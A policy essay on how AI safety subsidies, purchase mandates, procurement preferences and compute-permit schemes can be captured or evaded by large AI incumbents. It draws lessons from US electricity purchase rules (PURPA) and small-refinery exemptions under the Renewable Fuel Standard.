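# Designing AI safety incentive schemes that large incumbents cannot capture or evade

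## How safety incentive schemes work and how large firms can defeat them

An AI safety incentive scheme is a government programme that rewards AI developers for meeting safety requirements, either by paying them or by steering customers towards them. A developer that passes the scheme's tests (a "qualifying developer") receives a reward such as a tax credit or a guaranteed share of what hospitals spend on AI. Incumbents are the firms best placed to defeat such a scheme. They are large, established companies with enough power to influence a market or its rules, which in this field are the leading AI developers, cloud providers and chip suppliers. An incumbent can sometimes collect the reward without doing the safety work, or prevent others from collecting it.

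### Why developers may spend too little on safety

The case for paying companies to be safe is that a developer keeps much of the gain from making its model more capable, as revenue and market share, while the harm can fall on other people, such as a stranger whose intimate pictures someone fakes with the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure in which companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition adds to the problem because a firm that holds back a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

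Companies that supply AI models to other businesses would also have too little incentive to invest in safety, even if no third party were ever harmed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that rents its AI model to several competing businesses. The provider's safety training benefits all of them, but the provider earns money from it only through the fees it negotiates with each business, so it keeps only a fraction of the benefit. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the businesses pay a flat subscription and do some safety training of their own, and the value of the provider's safety data to them grows with the square root of its amount. Under Tsoy's formula, the provider then invests (1/2)², or a quarter, of what would be best for the industry as a whole. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output and bad advice, but not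 catastrophic risk. In the same model, however, the competing businesses themselves tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competitive pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools, meaning tools for making a model behave as people intend. That seems right for faults customers notice, since few companies will keep paying for a model that ignores instructions, but the argument is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, which suggests that a lack of motive was at least part of the problem.

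How lopsided is the spending? The legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), in *Racing to Safety*, put it strongly: what AI labs spend on capability is "tens to hundreds of times" what they spend on safety. Their abstract states the ratio as a fact, with no data or method attached. Other figures allow a rough check:

- Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research and development computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That leaves about 16 units of other research computing for every unit of safety.
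- The business intelligence firm Glass.ai identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four leading labs, or roughly one in thirty, for Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Three of the labs called the estimate too low. The total also includes employees who work on neither safety nor capability.
- OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and later left the team with 1% to 2%, according to Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*. That is between 50 and 100 to one, though for a single team.

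So "tens" looks about right, and none of these figures reaches "hundreds". They all depend on what counts as safety, because the same training can make a model both safer and more useful.

Judging whether spending is too low requires an estimate of the right amount, which a ratio alone doesn't provide. The economist Chad Jones has tried to estimate it with a model, and found that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk (Stanford GSB, 2026). Some of his scenarios go above 20%. A range that wide is a poor guide to a budget, but even its lower end is far above current spending.

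### Rewards instead of prohibitions

A government that wants more safety work can require it or reward it. A legal requirement penalizes any developer the law covers who doesn't comply, whereas a developer who ignores a reward scheme loses only the benefit. Rewards are therefore easier to accept, but they cannot stop a reckless developer from releasing a dangerous model.

The rewards discussed here are purchase schemes, which work through customers, and subsidies. A purchase mandate rewards qualifying developers by legally requiring certain buyers to obtain a set amount or share from them. A procurement preference gives those developers an advantage when the government itself buys. Subsidies provide financial support, such as the 25% tax credit in the *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

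Arbel's April 2026 essay gives the fullest political argument for rewards. Federal policy at the time treated AI as a race with China, and industry lobbyists had successfully presented even light rules as a European-style burden. Arbel argued that tax credits and procurement preferences avoid this political opposition because no senator has to defend restricting an American company.

Arbel saw rewards as more than a second-best option. Nobody yet knows in enough detail what a good safety mandate should require, and subsidised research could supply some of that knowledge. Practices that spread this way might later become the standard of "reasonable care" that courts apply in negligence cases. Rewards might also strengthen the position of people inside a company who already care about safety. Arbel cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. It set up its own safety body after the 1979 Three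 Mile Island accident, before regulators had codified the norms.

The claim that there is little downside is harder to accept, because firms can earn a subsidy by relabelling, which means reporting existing or unrelated spending as spending that qualifies. Arbel answers the objection that firms will pass off capability work as safety work by arguing that elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, given the damage to a firm's reputation. But relabelling isn't elaborate and may need only one accountant. An earlier draft of the tax proposal was more guarded about the risks, which the tax scholar Narotzki summarised as companies lobbying for weaker standards or exploiting loopholes. Relabelling wastes money, and a subsidy that mostly reaches incumbents also widens their lead over everybody else.

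The political half of the argument has quickly become dated. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Hashim (2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*) called this a de facto licensing regime. By September senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

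In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). One pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

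The support for mandates that Arbel found missing in April now exists, but passing them is still difficult. President Trump still resists anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and the new majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain. Rewards are no longer the only option under serious discussion, though they may still be easier to enact than mandates. Purchase mandates never had that advantage, because they impose costs on private buyers that somebody in Congress would have to defend.

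### One scheme from application to payment

An invented example shows the weak points. A government wants to build up safe AI developers that are independent of the incumbents, so it requires hospitals and banks to buy a fifth of their AI services from qualifying developers. It also pays those developers an extra $10 for every $100 of sales, to fund safety research. Northgate is a large cloud company, and Pell is a small developer that applies to join the scheme.

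Pell must first pass the eligibility test, which covers both who a developer is and how safe its work is. Incumbents cannot qualify. Under an affiliation rule, the agency counts firms under common ownership or control as one firm, so it also excludes any company in which an incumbent holds more than half the shares. Northgate holds 49% of Pell. It also supplies all of Pell's computing under a contract that it can end at a month's notice, so Pell's managers do nothing Northgate would dislike. Northgate therefore has de facto control, the practical power to direct a firm regardless of how much of its stock or votes one holds. Pell still qualifies because the agency looks only at the shareholding.

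Pell now sells $100 million of services a year and receives a benefit of $10 million on top. Northgate then raises Pell's computing bill by $9 million, so it ends up with nine-tenths of the money the government paid Pell. Economists use the term subsidy incidence for who ends up better off once prices have adjusted, as opposed to who receives the payment. Northgate could do the same to a truly independent Pell that had nowhere else to buy computing. In one case in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), which models a subsidy for firms that use an incumbent's AI, the incumbent even raises its fee by more than the whole subsidy.

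The scheme then has an auditor test Pell's model once a year, and it lets Pell choose the auditor from an approved list and pay for the audit. Pell hires the auditor that has never failed a company. That auditor can pass Pell without lying, by running shorter tests than its competitors. Real companies are close to this situation. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes independent external audits. The accord leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

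After three years, an outside researcher shows that Pell's model falls well below the required standard. The agency orders a clawback, which requires a recipient that breaks the conditions to repay the benefits it received. Pell owes $30 million but has only $3 million, because it paid the other $27 million to Northgate in computing fees. Pell goes bankrupt, and Northgate owes nothing because it is only a shareholder. Pell's engineers move to a new company, in which Northgate holds 49%.

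Northgate can also influence the scheme when the agency revises its safety tests. Models change fast, so the agency has to rewrite the tests every two years, and it needs people who know how models fail. Northgate employs many of these people and lends some to the drafting committee. They propose a thorough new test that requires an enormous amount of computing, and developers without a cloud company's backing drop out.

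Incumbents help draft the rules that would govern them, and a company that writes the first draft can propose the thresholds for government action. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill on frontier AI safety that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The bill differs from Northgate's pattern because it would bind only the largest developers and spare small rivals. But it would let the government block a model only by persuading a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

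### Capture, circumvention and avoision

Northgate's treatment of the drafting committee is an example of capture, which means bending a scheme's rules or administration towards the interests of the firms it is meant to discipline. An everyday example is a town taxi board whose members all own taxis and always decide that no more licences are needed. Capture doesn't require bribery or even bad faith. Hashim compares the flow of outside experts into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry, where a person's incentives may shift too subtly for anyone to notice.

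Circumvention, a broader term, means getting a scheme's benefits or escaping its duties in ways that defeat its purpose. Some circumvention is plainly illegal, as when a healthy driver uses a grandparent's disabled-parking badge to go shopping.

Avoision is conduct that obeys the letter of a rule while defeating its intent, and it lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), which classifies avoision under the EU's AI Act, adds that the conduct must also be worthwhile for the firm. It gives the example of seed producers who, once the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get similar crops that fell outside the definition. Avoision lets a firm save the cost of compliance without risking a fine. By the estimates the paper cites, complying with the AI Act can cost as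 much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines for breaking it run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

A scheme can fail in this way without anyone breaking the law. Pell broke a condition of the scheme, perhaps without knowing it, but Northgate broke no rules. A company is allowed to hold 49% of another, raise its prices, let a subsidiary's bills go unpaid and offer advice to a government committee. Larger fines would not have helped, because there was no offence to punish.

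A scheme can also fail when companies claim its subsidies honestly. Suppose a developer had already decided to spend $100 million on safety research and claims a 25% credit on it. The government pays $25 million and gets no additional research. The scheme lacks additionality, the extent to which a subsidy causes safety work that would not have been done anyway. ARI tries to address this by requiring a company to spend more than it did the previous year.

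### What exists as of December 2026

A search of news coverage found no jurisdiction that requires private buyers to use safety-compliant AI developers. The search did not cover Chinese or South Korean rules, which could include such a requirement.

The nearest match is an order that California's governor issued on 30 March 2026, which applies only to public buyers. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order N-5-26*, the order gave state agencies 120 days to develop certification criteria for AI vendors that want state contracts. Vendors would have to explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. These concerns are narrower than the catastrophic risks that worry Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, and the order does not affect existing contracts.

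Most other AI safety measures are either voluntary commitments or legal requirements. The White House accord carries no penalties. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting that impose duties on developers instead of offering them rewards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. Evidence about how firms behave under purchase duties and subsidies must therefore come mostly from older programmes in electricity, fuel, radio spectrum, medicines and government contracting. These comparisons are limited because no instrument measures an AI model's safety the way a meter measures electricity.

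## Purchase mandates and procurement preferences

A government that requires hospitals and banks to buy a fifth of their AI from qualifying developers has to make at least seven separate decisions, and a large firm can exploit each of them.

| Choice | How a firm can exploit it |
|---|---|
| Who must buy | A bank hands its AI work to a consultancy outside the duty and buys the finished reports |
| How much | If the duty counts queries, a hospital sends trivial ones to the qualifying developer and keeps the important work with the incumbent |
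| From whom | An incumbent sells through a company it controls, as Northgate did through Pell |
| At what price | A developer locks in a price that soon turns out to be far too high |
| Whether a buyer may supply itself | A bank sets up its own qualifying developer and pays it whatever it likes |
| Whether buyers may trade credits | A firm hoards credits that its rivals need, or sells credits for purchases that never happened |
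| Who is exempt | A large company claims an exemption meant for small ones |

A credit here is a certificate that a purchase took place. A buyer with more credits than it needs can sell the spare ones to a buyer with too few.

A procurement preference raises most of the same questions as a purchase mandate, but the government is the buyer. It is weaker because an official who prefers the incumbent can write a specification that only the incumbent meets. Two American energy programmes have tried most of these choices over several decades.

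### A duty to buy from small power plants

In the 1970s most American electric utilities were local monopolies that owned both the power stations and the wires. An independent generator could sell only to the local utility, which was also its competitor. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) required utilities to buy power from "qualifying facilities". These were either cogeneration plants, which use their waste heat, or plants of up to 80 megawatts that ran mainly on renewable sources or waste.

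Congress capped the price at the utility's "avoided cost", the cost of the power that the purchase replaced. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) set the price at the full avoided cost in 1980, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1983. Suppose a utility would have burned $50 of gas to generate a megawatt-hour. A wind farm that supplies that megawatt-hour instead receives $50, and the utility's customers are no worse off. A wind farm that also lets the utility delay building a power station receives something for that saving too.

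State regulators had to turn this principle into prices. They could fairly easily work out how much fuel a utility had saved on a given afternoon. But few banks will lend money to build a wind farm whose income could halve next year, so FERC let generators choose a price fixed in advance. To set that price, regulators had to estimate avoided cost by forecasting fuel prices many years ahead.

Buyers can overpay for years when a purchase mandate fixes prices in advance and doesn't limit the quantity, as happened in California. In September 1983 the state's utilities commission approved a standard contract, Interim Standard Offer No. 4, that let developers lock in forecast energy prices for up to ten years of a term that could run for thirty. The forecasts assumed that oil and gas would keep getting more expensive. Any qualifying developer could sign, and the commission set no limit on the total.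 So many signed that the commission suspended the offer in April 1985, and the price of oil collapsed the following year. The utilities kept paying the forecast prices for power they could have generated more cheaply, and passed the cost on to their customers.

This could happen without anyone cheating, because the commission guessed a price and then let developers sell as much as they wanted at that price. A bad guess would have cost far less if the commission had bought a limited amount at a time and revised the price between rounds. The hospital scheme limits the quantity by fixing it at a fifth, but a long contract at a fixed price could still lock in a bad price.

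Developers could get around the 80-megawatt size cap. FERC treated generators as one plant if they had the same owner, used the same energy source and stood within a mile of each other. A developer could therefore split a 160-megawatt wind farm into two qualifying ones by leaving a gap of just over a mile between them. This required little sacrifice, since wind turbines have to stand well apart anyway.

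Idaho had the same trouble with a much lower limit. It offered its published prices to projects with an average output of up to 10 megawatts, and developers broke large wind farms into pieces of about that size. In 2011 the state's regulators cut the limit for wind and solar projects to 100 kilowatts, a hundredth of the old figure. Larger projects could still sell their power but had to negotiate a price individually. The lower limit stopped the splitting, but it took the simple contract at published prices away from genuinely small developers.

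FERC tried a subtler fix in Order No. 872 of July 2020. Plants with a common owner and energy source still count as one if they are a mile or less apart, and as separate if they are ten miles or more apart. Between those distances, FERC presumes they are separate, but a utility can challenge this with evidence such as a shared operator, grid connection or source of finance. The fixed distances keep most cases out of dispute. A developer can still split a project by leaving a ten-mile gap, but the extra land and cables make that expensive.

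Regulators cannot use distance to tell whether two AI companies are really the same developer. Rivals can share a building, and companies on different continents can sell the same model under two names. An AI developer can also split into several companies with little more than legal paperwork, while splitting a wind farm costs money. FERC's structure might still work if regulators replaced distance with a more relevant test. For instance, they could always count companies that sell copies of one model as one developer, and count companies that merely share a cloud provider as separate until a challenger shows otherwise.

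Regulators must also decide which measure of size to use. A solar project in Montana could generate 160 megawatts but deliver only 80 to the grid at once. FERC ruled in 2020 that the project was too big to qualify, then reversed itself in 2021. An AI developer could similarly have modest sales and enormous computing power, or the reverse.

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress also let FERC release a utility from the duty to buy wherever qualifying plants had fair access to a competitive wholesale market. FERC then presumed that plants above 20 megawatts had such access in the big organised markets, which cover much of the Northeast and Midwest. In 2020 it lowered the threshold to 5 megawatts for renewable plants. To keep relying on the duty, the owner of a plant above the threshold has to prove that the plant lacks access. The 2005 act also removed the limit on how much of a qualifying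 plant a utility could own.

Ending a purchase mandate once generators have access to a market is sensible enough, because a generator that can sell to anybody doesn't need a customer that is required to buy. But market access doesn't guarantee a sale, and a plant that can sell only at today's price may never get built. An AI incumbent could list qualifying developers in its online store, next to its own models, and then use the same argument to ask the government to end the mandate. It would be safer to end the mandate only after independent developers had won a certain share of sales without help.

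### What avoided cost could mean for AI

A megawatt-hour from a wind farm does the same work as one from a gas plant, and regulators can price differences in timing and reliability. AI models differ much more, so it is hard to tell what a purchase from Pell displaces.

Under the simplest rule, the buyer would pay the qualifying developer whatever the incumbent charges per token (the unit of text by which AI companies usually bill). The buyer would then overpay for a weaker model, because it would also have to pay to correct more mistakes. Suppose a hospital uses AI to summarise patient records. The incumbent charges $1 a record, and staff have to correct 2% of the summaries at $20 each, which brings the total cost to $1.40 a record. If the qualifying developer's model gets 6% wrong, corrections alone cost $1.20 a record, so the hospital could pay that developer at most 20 cents a record without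 spending more than it would with the incumbent.

The figure falls to zero at an error rate of 7%, so a small difference in quality can eliminate the whole payment. A scheme that priced AI this way might support only developers already nearly as good as the incumbents. Someone would also have to measure error rates on each buyer's own work, because a model that summarises records well may be poor at reading contracts.

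Incumbents could also manipulate the reference price. Northgate could cut its prices for a year to lower what independent developers receive. If it controlled Pell, it could instead raise those payments by keeping a high list price while giving hospitals private discounts. PURPA's utilities were less able to do this because state regulators examined their costs, but AI companies mostly negotiate with large customers in private.

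A government could avoid calculating the price by inviting qualifying developers to bid for a fixed number of patient records at a minimum quality. FERC's 2020 order similarly allows states to set PURPA prices through competitive bidding. This should work with ten independent bidders, but it would work badly with three if Northgate controlled two of them.

Avoided cost includes little reward for safety, however the government calculates it. FERC ruled in 1995 that states could not add a bonus for environmental benefits to the avoided-cost rate unless the bonus reflected costs the utility would actually have incurred. By the same logic, a hospital's avoided cost would include the cost of lawsuits that a safer model prevents, but not the harm that a less safe model does to people with no connection to the hospital. Preventing that harm is a large part of the scheme's purpose, so the government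 would have to pay for safety separately.

### Small refineries that belong to large companies

The Renewable Fuel Standard is closer to the hospital scheme because it sets a quota. Refiners and fuel importers must add biofuel to the American fuel supply, in an amount equal to 15.5% of their gasoline and diesel for 2026, according to Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power*. Biofuel comes with tradable credits called RINs, each representing roughly a gallon of ethanol. Refiners can earn credits by blending biofuel themselves or buy them from others.

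Self-supply has caused less trouble under the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) than one might expect. In its *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reports that refiners who blend their own biofuel get credits no more cheaply than those who buy them. Competition makes the blenders pass on the credit's value as a discount on their fuel. A bank that owned its only qualifying supplier would face no such pressure. Credit trading has also attracted fraud. The owner of Clean Green Fuel, a Maryland firm, sold about $9 million of credits for biodiesel he never made.

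The exemptions have caused much more trouble. A refinery can request one if it processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day and the quota would cause it "disproportionate economic hardship". Congress applied the size limit to the refinery rather than its owner, and EPA notes that large multinationals own many of these "small" refineries. For 2025, EPA gave a full exemption to Chevron's Salt Lake City refinery and half exemptions to a Marathon refinery and a Phillips 66 refinery. HF Sinclair petitioned for five refineries and won relief for three.

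These companies met the definition because they happened to own small refineries, and they didn't have to split anything or hide who owned it. An affiliation rule would have combined each company's refineries before comparing the total with the limit.

The hardship half of the test has changed even more than the volumes. A Department of Energy study in 2009 found no small refinery that would suffer disproportionate hardship. Congress told the department to repeat the study and consult the refineries, and the second study found 14. The department scored each refinery on whether the quota hit it unusually hard and whether the quota threatened its survival. At first, a refinery generally needed a high score on both. In December 2015, congressional negotiators told the department to recommend a half exemption for a high score on either, and EPA then began granting full exemptions to refineries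 for which the department had recommended half.

The number of exemptions rose from 7 for 2015 to 35 for 2017, and the exempted volume rose from 290 million credits to 1.82 billion, according to Growth Energy's *Small Refinery Exemptions (SREs) under the Renewable Fuel Standard* (2025). Growth Energy is a biofuel trade group that wants fewer exemptions, but its figures from 2019 onwards closely match EPA's.

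In April and June 2022, EPA reversed course and denied 105 petitions. It argued that refiners recover the cost of credits through higher fuel prices, so the quota caused them no hardship. A federal appeals court threw out those denials in 2024, partly because EPA had not shown that every small refinery could recover its costs. EPA then went back to relying mainly on the Department of Energy's scores and resumed granting exemptions. EPA (2021) had listed no exempted fuel for 2019, but EPA (2025) exempted 1.46 billion credits for that year.

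That August 2025 round covered 175 petitions and 5.34 billion credits. EPA (2025) exempted another 740 million in November, EPA (2026) added 160 million on 3 August 2026, and the decisions of 31 August added 1.76 billion, for a total of 8 billion credits in just over a year. Biofuel producers didn't lose 8 billion gallons of sales, because many of the exemptions were for past years, and refineries that had already complied got their old credits back. Some of those credits may have expired and become worthless.

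The 1.76 billion credits for 2025 matter more, because that year's compliance deadline had not yet passed. BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners* reports that ethanol credits cost $2.07 each on the day of the decision. At that price, the exemptions would be worth about $3.6 billion. An exempt refinery may profit from its exemption if competitors raise their fuel prices to cover the cost of credits, because it can charge the same prices without buying any.

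When the Department of Energy scores whether the quota threatens a refinery's survival, it assumes that the refinery recovers none of its credit costs. EPA concedes that this probably overstates the real cost. EPA also reviewed the particular facts of each refinery, but this review did not change the outcome of any petition. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because EPA keeps the appendices on individual refineries confidential.

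Somebody also has to bear the cost of an exemption. EPA turns the national target into a percentage each refiner must meet, and the formula originally counted only exemptions already granted. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* explains, EPA used to grant most exemptions later, so the biofuel industry lost those sales. In 2020 EPA began to estimate future exemptions from a three-year average. EPA (2026) estimated exemptions for 2025 at 990 million credits, which was 770 million too low.

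EPA first planned to shift 70% of its estimated exemptions onto other refiners in 2026 and 2027, and said it would not correct the figure later, according to Mondaq's *EPA Issues Decisions On Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026). But in October 2026 it proposed making other refiners cover the missing 770 million credits too, either over both years or entirely in 2027, according to Biomass Magazine's *EPA proposes 2 options for reallocating waived 2025 RFS blending obligations*. The comment period closed on 4 December, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026).

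The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, complains that moving the obligations rewards exempt refineries at everyone else's expense. On the other side, the Renewable Fuels Association has challenged both August 2026 rounds of exemptions in court (AgWired, *RFA Files Challenge to Small Refinery Exemptions*, 2026).

In May 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would base relief on the size of the company instead of the refinery. The vote was 218 to 203, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes bill to boost ethanol with year-round sales of higher blends* (2026). Under the House Rules Committee's *Rules Committee Print 119–28* (2026), the current exemptions would end in 2028, and small refining companies would get a 75% cut in their quota. The 75,000-barrel limit would cover the fuel output of the whole group, including parents, subsidiaries, joint ventures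 and spin-offs. A company that outgrew the limit would lose the relief for good, even if it shrank again. This would stop companies from moving back and forth across the limit, but it would also give a small company a strong reason not to grow past it.

The bill keeps one exemption for individual refineries, available only to those that the quota alone would force to close. It would cap these exemptions at the equivalent of 150 million gallons of ethanol in 2028, less than a tenth of what EPA exempted for 2025. The petitions would be public, and a refinery that had changed owners since the law passed could not apply.

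The main objection is that small refineries would close. Representative Guthrie, who managed the bill for the Republicans, acknowledged this concern in the floor debate (Congressional Record, 2026). It has some force, since Chevron has no obligation to keep a loss-making refinery open even though it can afford to. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) suggests a compromise that would keep the exemptions but judge hardship by the parent company's spending on credits as a share of its revenue.

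Farm Policy News reported that a Republican Senate aide called the House bill a "nonstarter". Congress had still not finished the legislation in early December (Paraskova, 2026, *Corn Farmers Want More Ethanol In Your Gas*), so the old definition applies for now.

An AI mandate would also have to specify whether to count subsidiaries separately or as part of their parent company, for both buyers and sellers. A hospital group might claim an exemption for each of its small hospitals, and an incumbent might present each of its subsidiaries as a small developer. The case for counting whole companies looks stronger in AI than in refining. A small refinery may have costs that its parent's size does not reduce, whereas an AI subsidiary can usually draw on its parent's models, computing and engineers. But AI has no equivalent of barrels per day for measuring size. A regulator would have to choose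 between revenue, users and computing power, and a company could try to appear small on whichever measure the regulator chose.

### Procurement proposals for AI

The AI proposals are much less detailed than either energy programme. Arbel suggests an "AI Safety Charter" for firms that demonstrate "safety leadership". Members would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research.

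Arbel leaves most of the design choices open. The charter would apply to federal buyers, but Arbel doesn't specify how much they should buy from members, how much more they may pay, or whether an incumbent's subsidiary can join. The subsidiary question may not matter if incumbents can join directly, and the largest laboratories are best placed to meet a "leadership" standard. The promise of simpler compliance is also a little awkward, since it would reward firms for safety by loosening other rules. Arbel cites the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic to show how much federal purchasing matters, but there the government was using its purchasing power to weaken a developer's safeguards.

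Arbel's other, more specific idea for buyers is an "AI Safety Usage Credit", which would give businesses and individuals a tax reduction, perhaps 10% per token, when they use a certified AI service. This settles the price without calculating avoided cost, and buyers who think the certified model is bad can ignore the credit. But the credit would be available on every sale, so most of the money would probably go to the certified companies that already had the most customers. The total is also uncapped, which is the choice that hurt California, and a supplier could increase it by making its model produce longer answers.

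Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the tax credit memo, has called for a safety review before developers sell AI to the federal government. Such a review restricts which developers an agency may buy from, but not how much it buys or at what price, so it can block sales of an unsafe model without guaranteeing any sales of a safe one. It would also need a rule for updates, because a developer could pass with one version of its model and supply a different one a month later.

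Under California's procurement order, described earlier, a certificate also lets a vendor compete for state contracts but obliges no agency to choose it. The vendor earns the certificate partly by explaining its safeguards, which is easier for a company with a large compliance department. Existing contracts stay as they are, so an incumbent that signed a long contract before the criteria took effect could delay meeting the new conditions for years.

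Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that government purchasing can change how companies behave. They point to the US military, whose $916 billion annual budget leads suppliers around the world to follow its purchasing rules. They also warn that the cost of meeting such rules can keep new firms out, so a preference meant to help independent developers could end up protecting incumbents from them. The comparison with defence also overstates governments' influence over AI developers. The Pentagon is by far the most important customer for a company that makes warships, but AI developers have many other customers and can refuse conditions they dislike.

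### Tradable permits for computing

Another group of proposals would make AI companies the buyers. In a cap-and-trade system, the government limits the total amount of some activity and issues permits that firms can trade. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* applies this idea to computing power. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes, limit the computing power available for them, and require developers to hold enough permits for each run.

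The safety incentive comes from a multiplier that depends on independent evaluations. For a training run that uses 100 units of computing, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5 would need 50 permits, while a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would need 200. If permits were expensive, the savings could cover the cost of better safeguards.

Christoph uses the European Union's carbon market as the model. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but they later tightened the limit, and the emissions covered by the system have fallen by about 47%. Christoph acknowledges that the comparison is weak because computing is not itself a harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the same amount of computing could train a dangerous model or a harmless one. The multiplier has to account for that difference, so the scheme still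 depends on somebody being able to measure safety.

Christoph also lists the splitting of training runs as an unsolved problem, which resembles the gap in the wind farm. A developer could divide a run of 100 units into four runs of 25, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Each run might fall below the threshold, yet the final model would be the same. The obvious remedy is to count all the computing that went into a model, including any earlier models it was built on, and to count affiliated companies together.

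Christoph does not limit how many permits one company may hold. Only a few companies train the largest AI models, and the richest could afford to buy extra permits just to keep a rival from training. This matters less in a carbon market, where no single firm is likely to buy up a whole continent's permits. A limit on holdings, or permits that expired if unused, would make such hoarding harder.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits for running models instead of training them. Their aim is to save energy and help smaller companies, so the scheme contains no safety test. It is still worth a closer look because they specify who gets the permits. Each company receives a free allowance:

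allowance = computing used × energy benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the amount of energy that a unit of computing should need. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the government could lower it for a company that broke the rules or abused a monopoly. Because officials set the factor separately for each company, companies also have a reason to lobby over it.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less computing under their scheme. In their model a company's losses from poor performance are 1/xᵏ, where x is the computing it uses and k describes how quickly more computing helps. Each unit costs a. Without permits, the company's best choice is

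x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With permits, every unit it uses is also a unit it can't sell at the permit price b, so its best choice falls to

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1, a is 0.01 and b is 0.03, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to 5.

The proof treats each company's allowance as fixed, but the allocation formula raises the allowance as the company uses more computing, which changes the result. Suppose the allowance responds at once and a company earns t units of permitted computing for every unit it uses. Using another unit then costs it a + b(1 − t). A company as efficient as the benchmark has t = 1, so the permit price no longer affects its decision and it goes back to using 10 units. A company that is 20% more efficient has t = 1.2, and its best choice is now about 16 units, more than it would use with no scheme.

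A delay would weaken this effect. Bornstein and Bedi mention the two-year rolling average in the EU's carbon market, which would make a company wait for its extra permits. But the largest users would still receive the most free permits, and the total would still rise with demand. To cap the total, the government would have to fix it first and then divide it up.

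## Tax credits and grants for safety spending

Purchase schemes and permits reward safety indirectly, through what customers buy or what computing costs, while a subsidy can pay for safety work directly. The government then has to know how much of that work a developer has done, and most of the evidence is in the developer's own accounts.

### Two American proposals

The simpler proposal comes from a two-page memo of March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*. A developer would get a tax credit of 25%, so that every dollar of qualifying safety research took 25 cents off its tax bill. In return it would have to:

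- spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before
- publish its findings, apart from details that would create a security risk
- maintain a public policy on how it assesses and handles the dangers of its models

The credit would expire after ten years, which would give Congress a reason to check whether it had worked. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run it with advice from technical agencies. Eight areas of research would qualify: safety, alignment, security, governance, transparency, fairness, privacy and "human-AI collaboration". ARI planned to press Republicans to include the credit in the 2025 budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), but the law Congress passed that July left it out.

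The memo doesn't specify whether the credit covers all of a developer's safety spending or only the increase. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a longer explanation by ARI's Haykel, suggests that it covers all of it. In Haykel's hypothetical example, a developer with $40 million of qualifying spending receives 25% of the total, or $10 million. The previous year's spending is then only a threshold that the developer has to exceed. But Haykel also treats the $10 million as untaxed income, which would save the developer only $2.1 million at the 21% federal corporate tax rate, a subsidy of about 5%. ARI presumably means the full 25%, but a bill would have to specify that.

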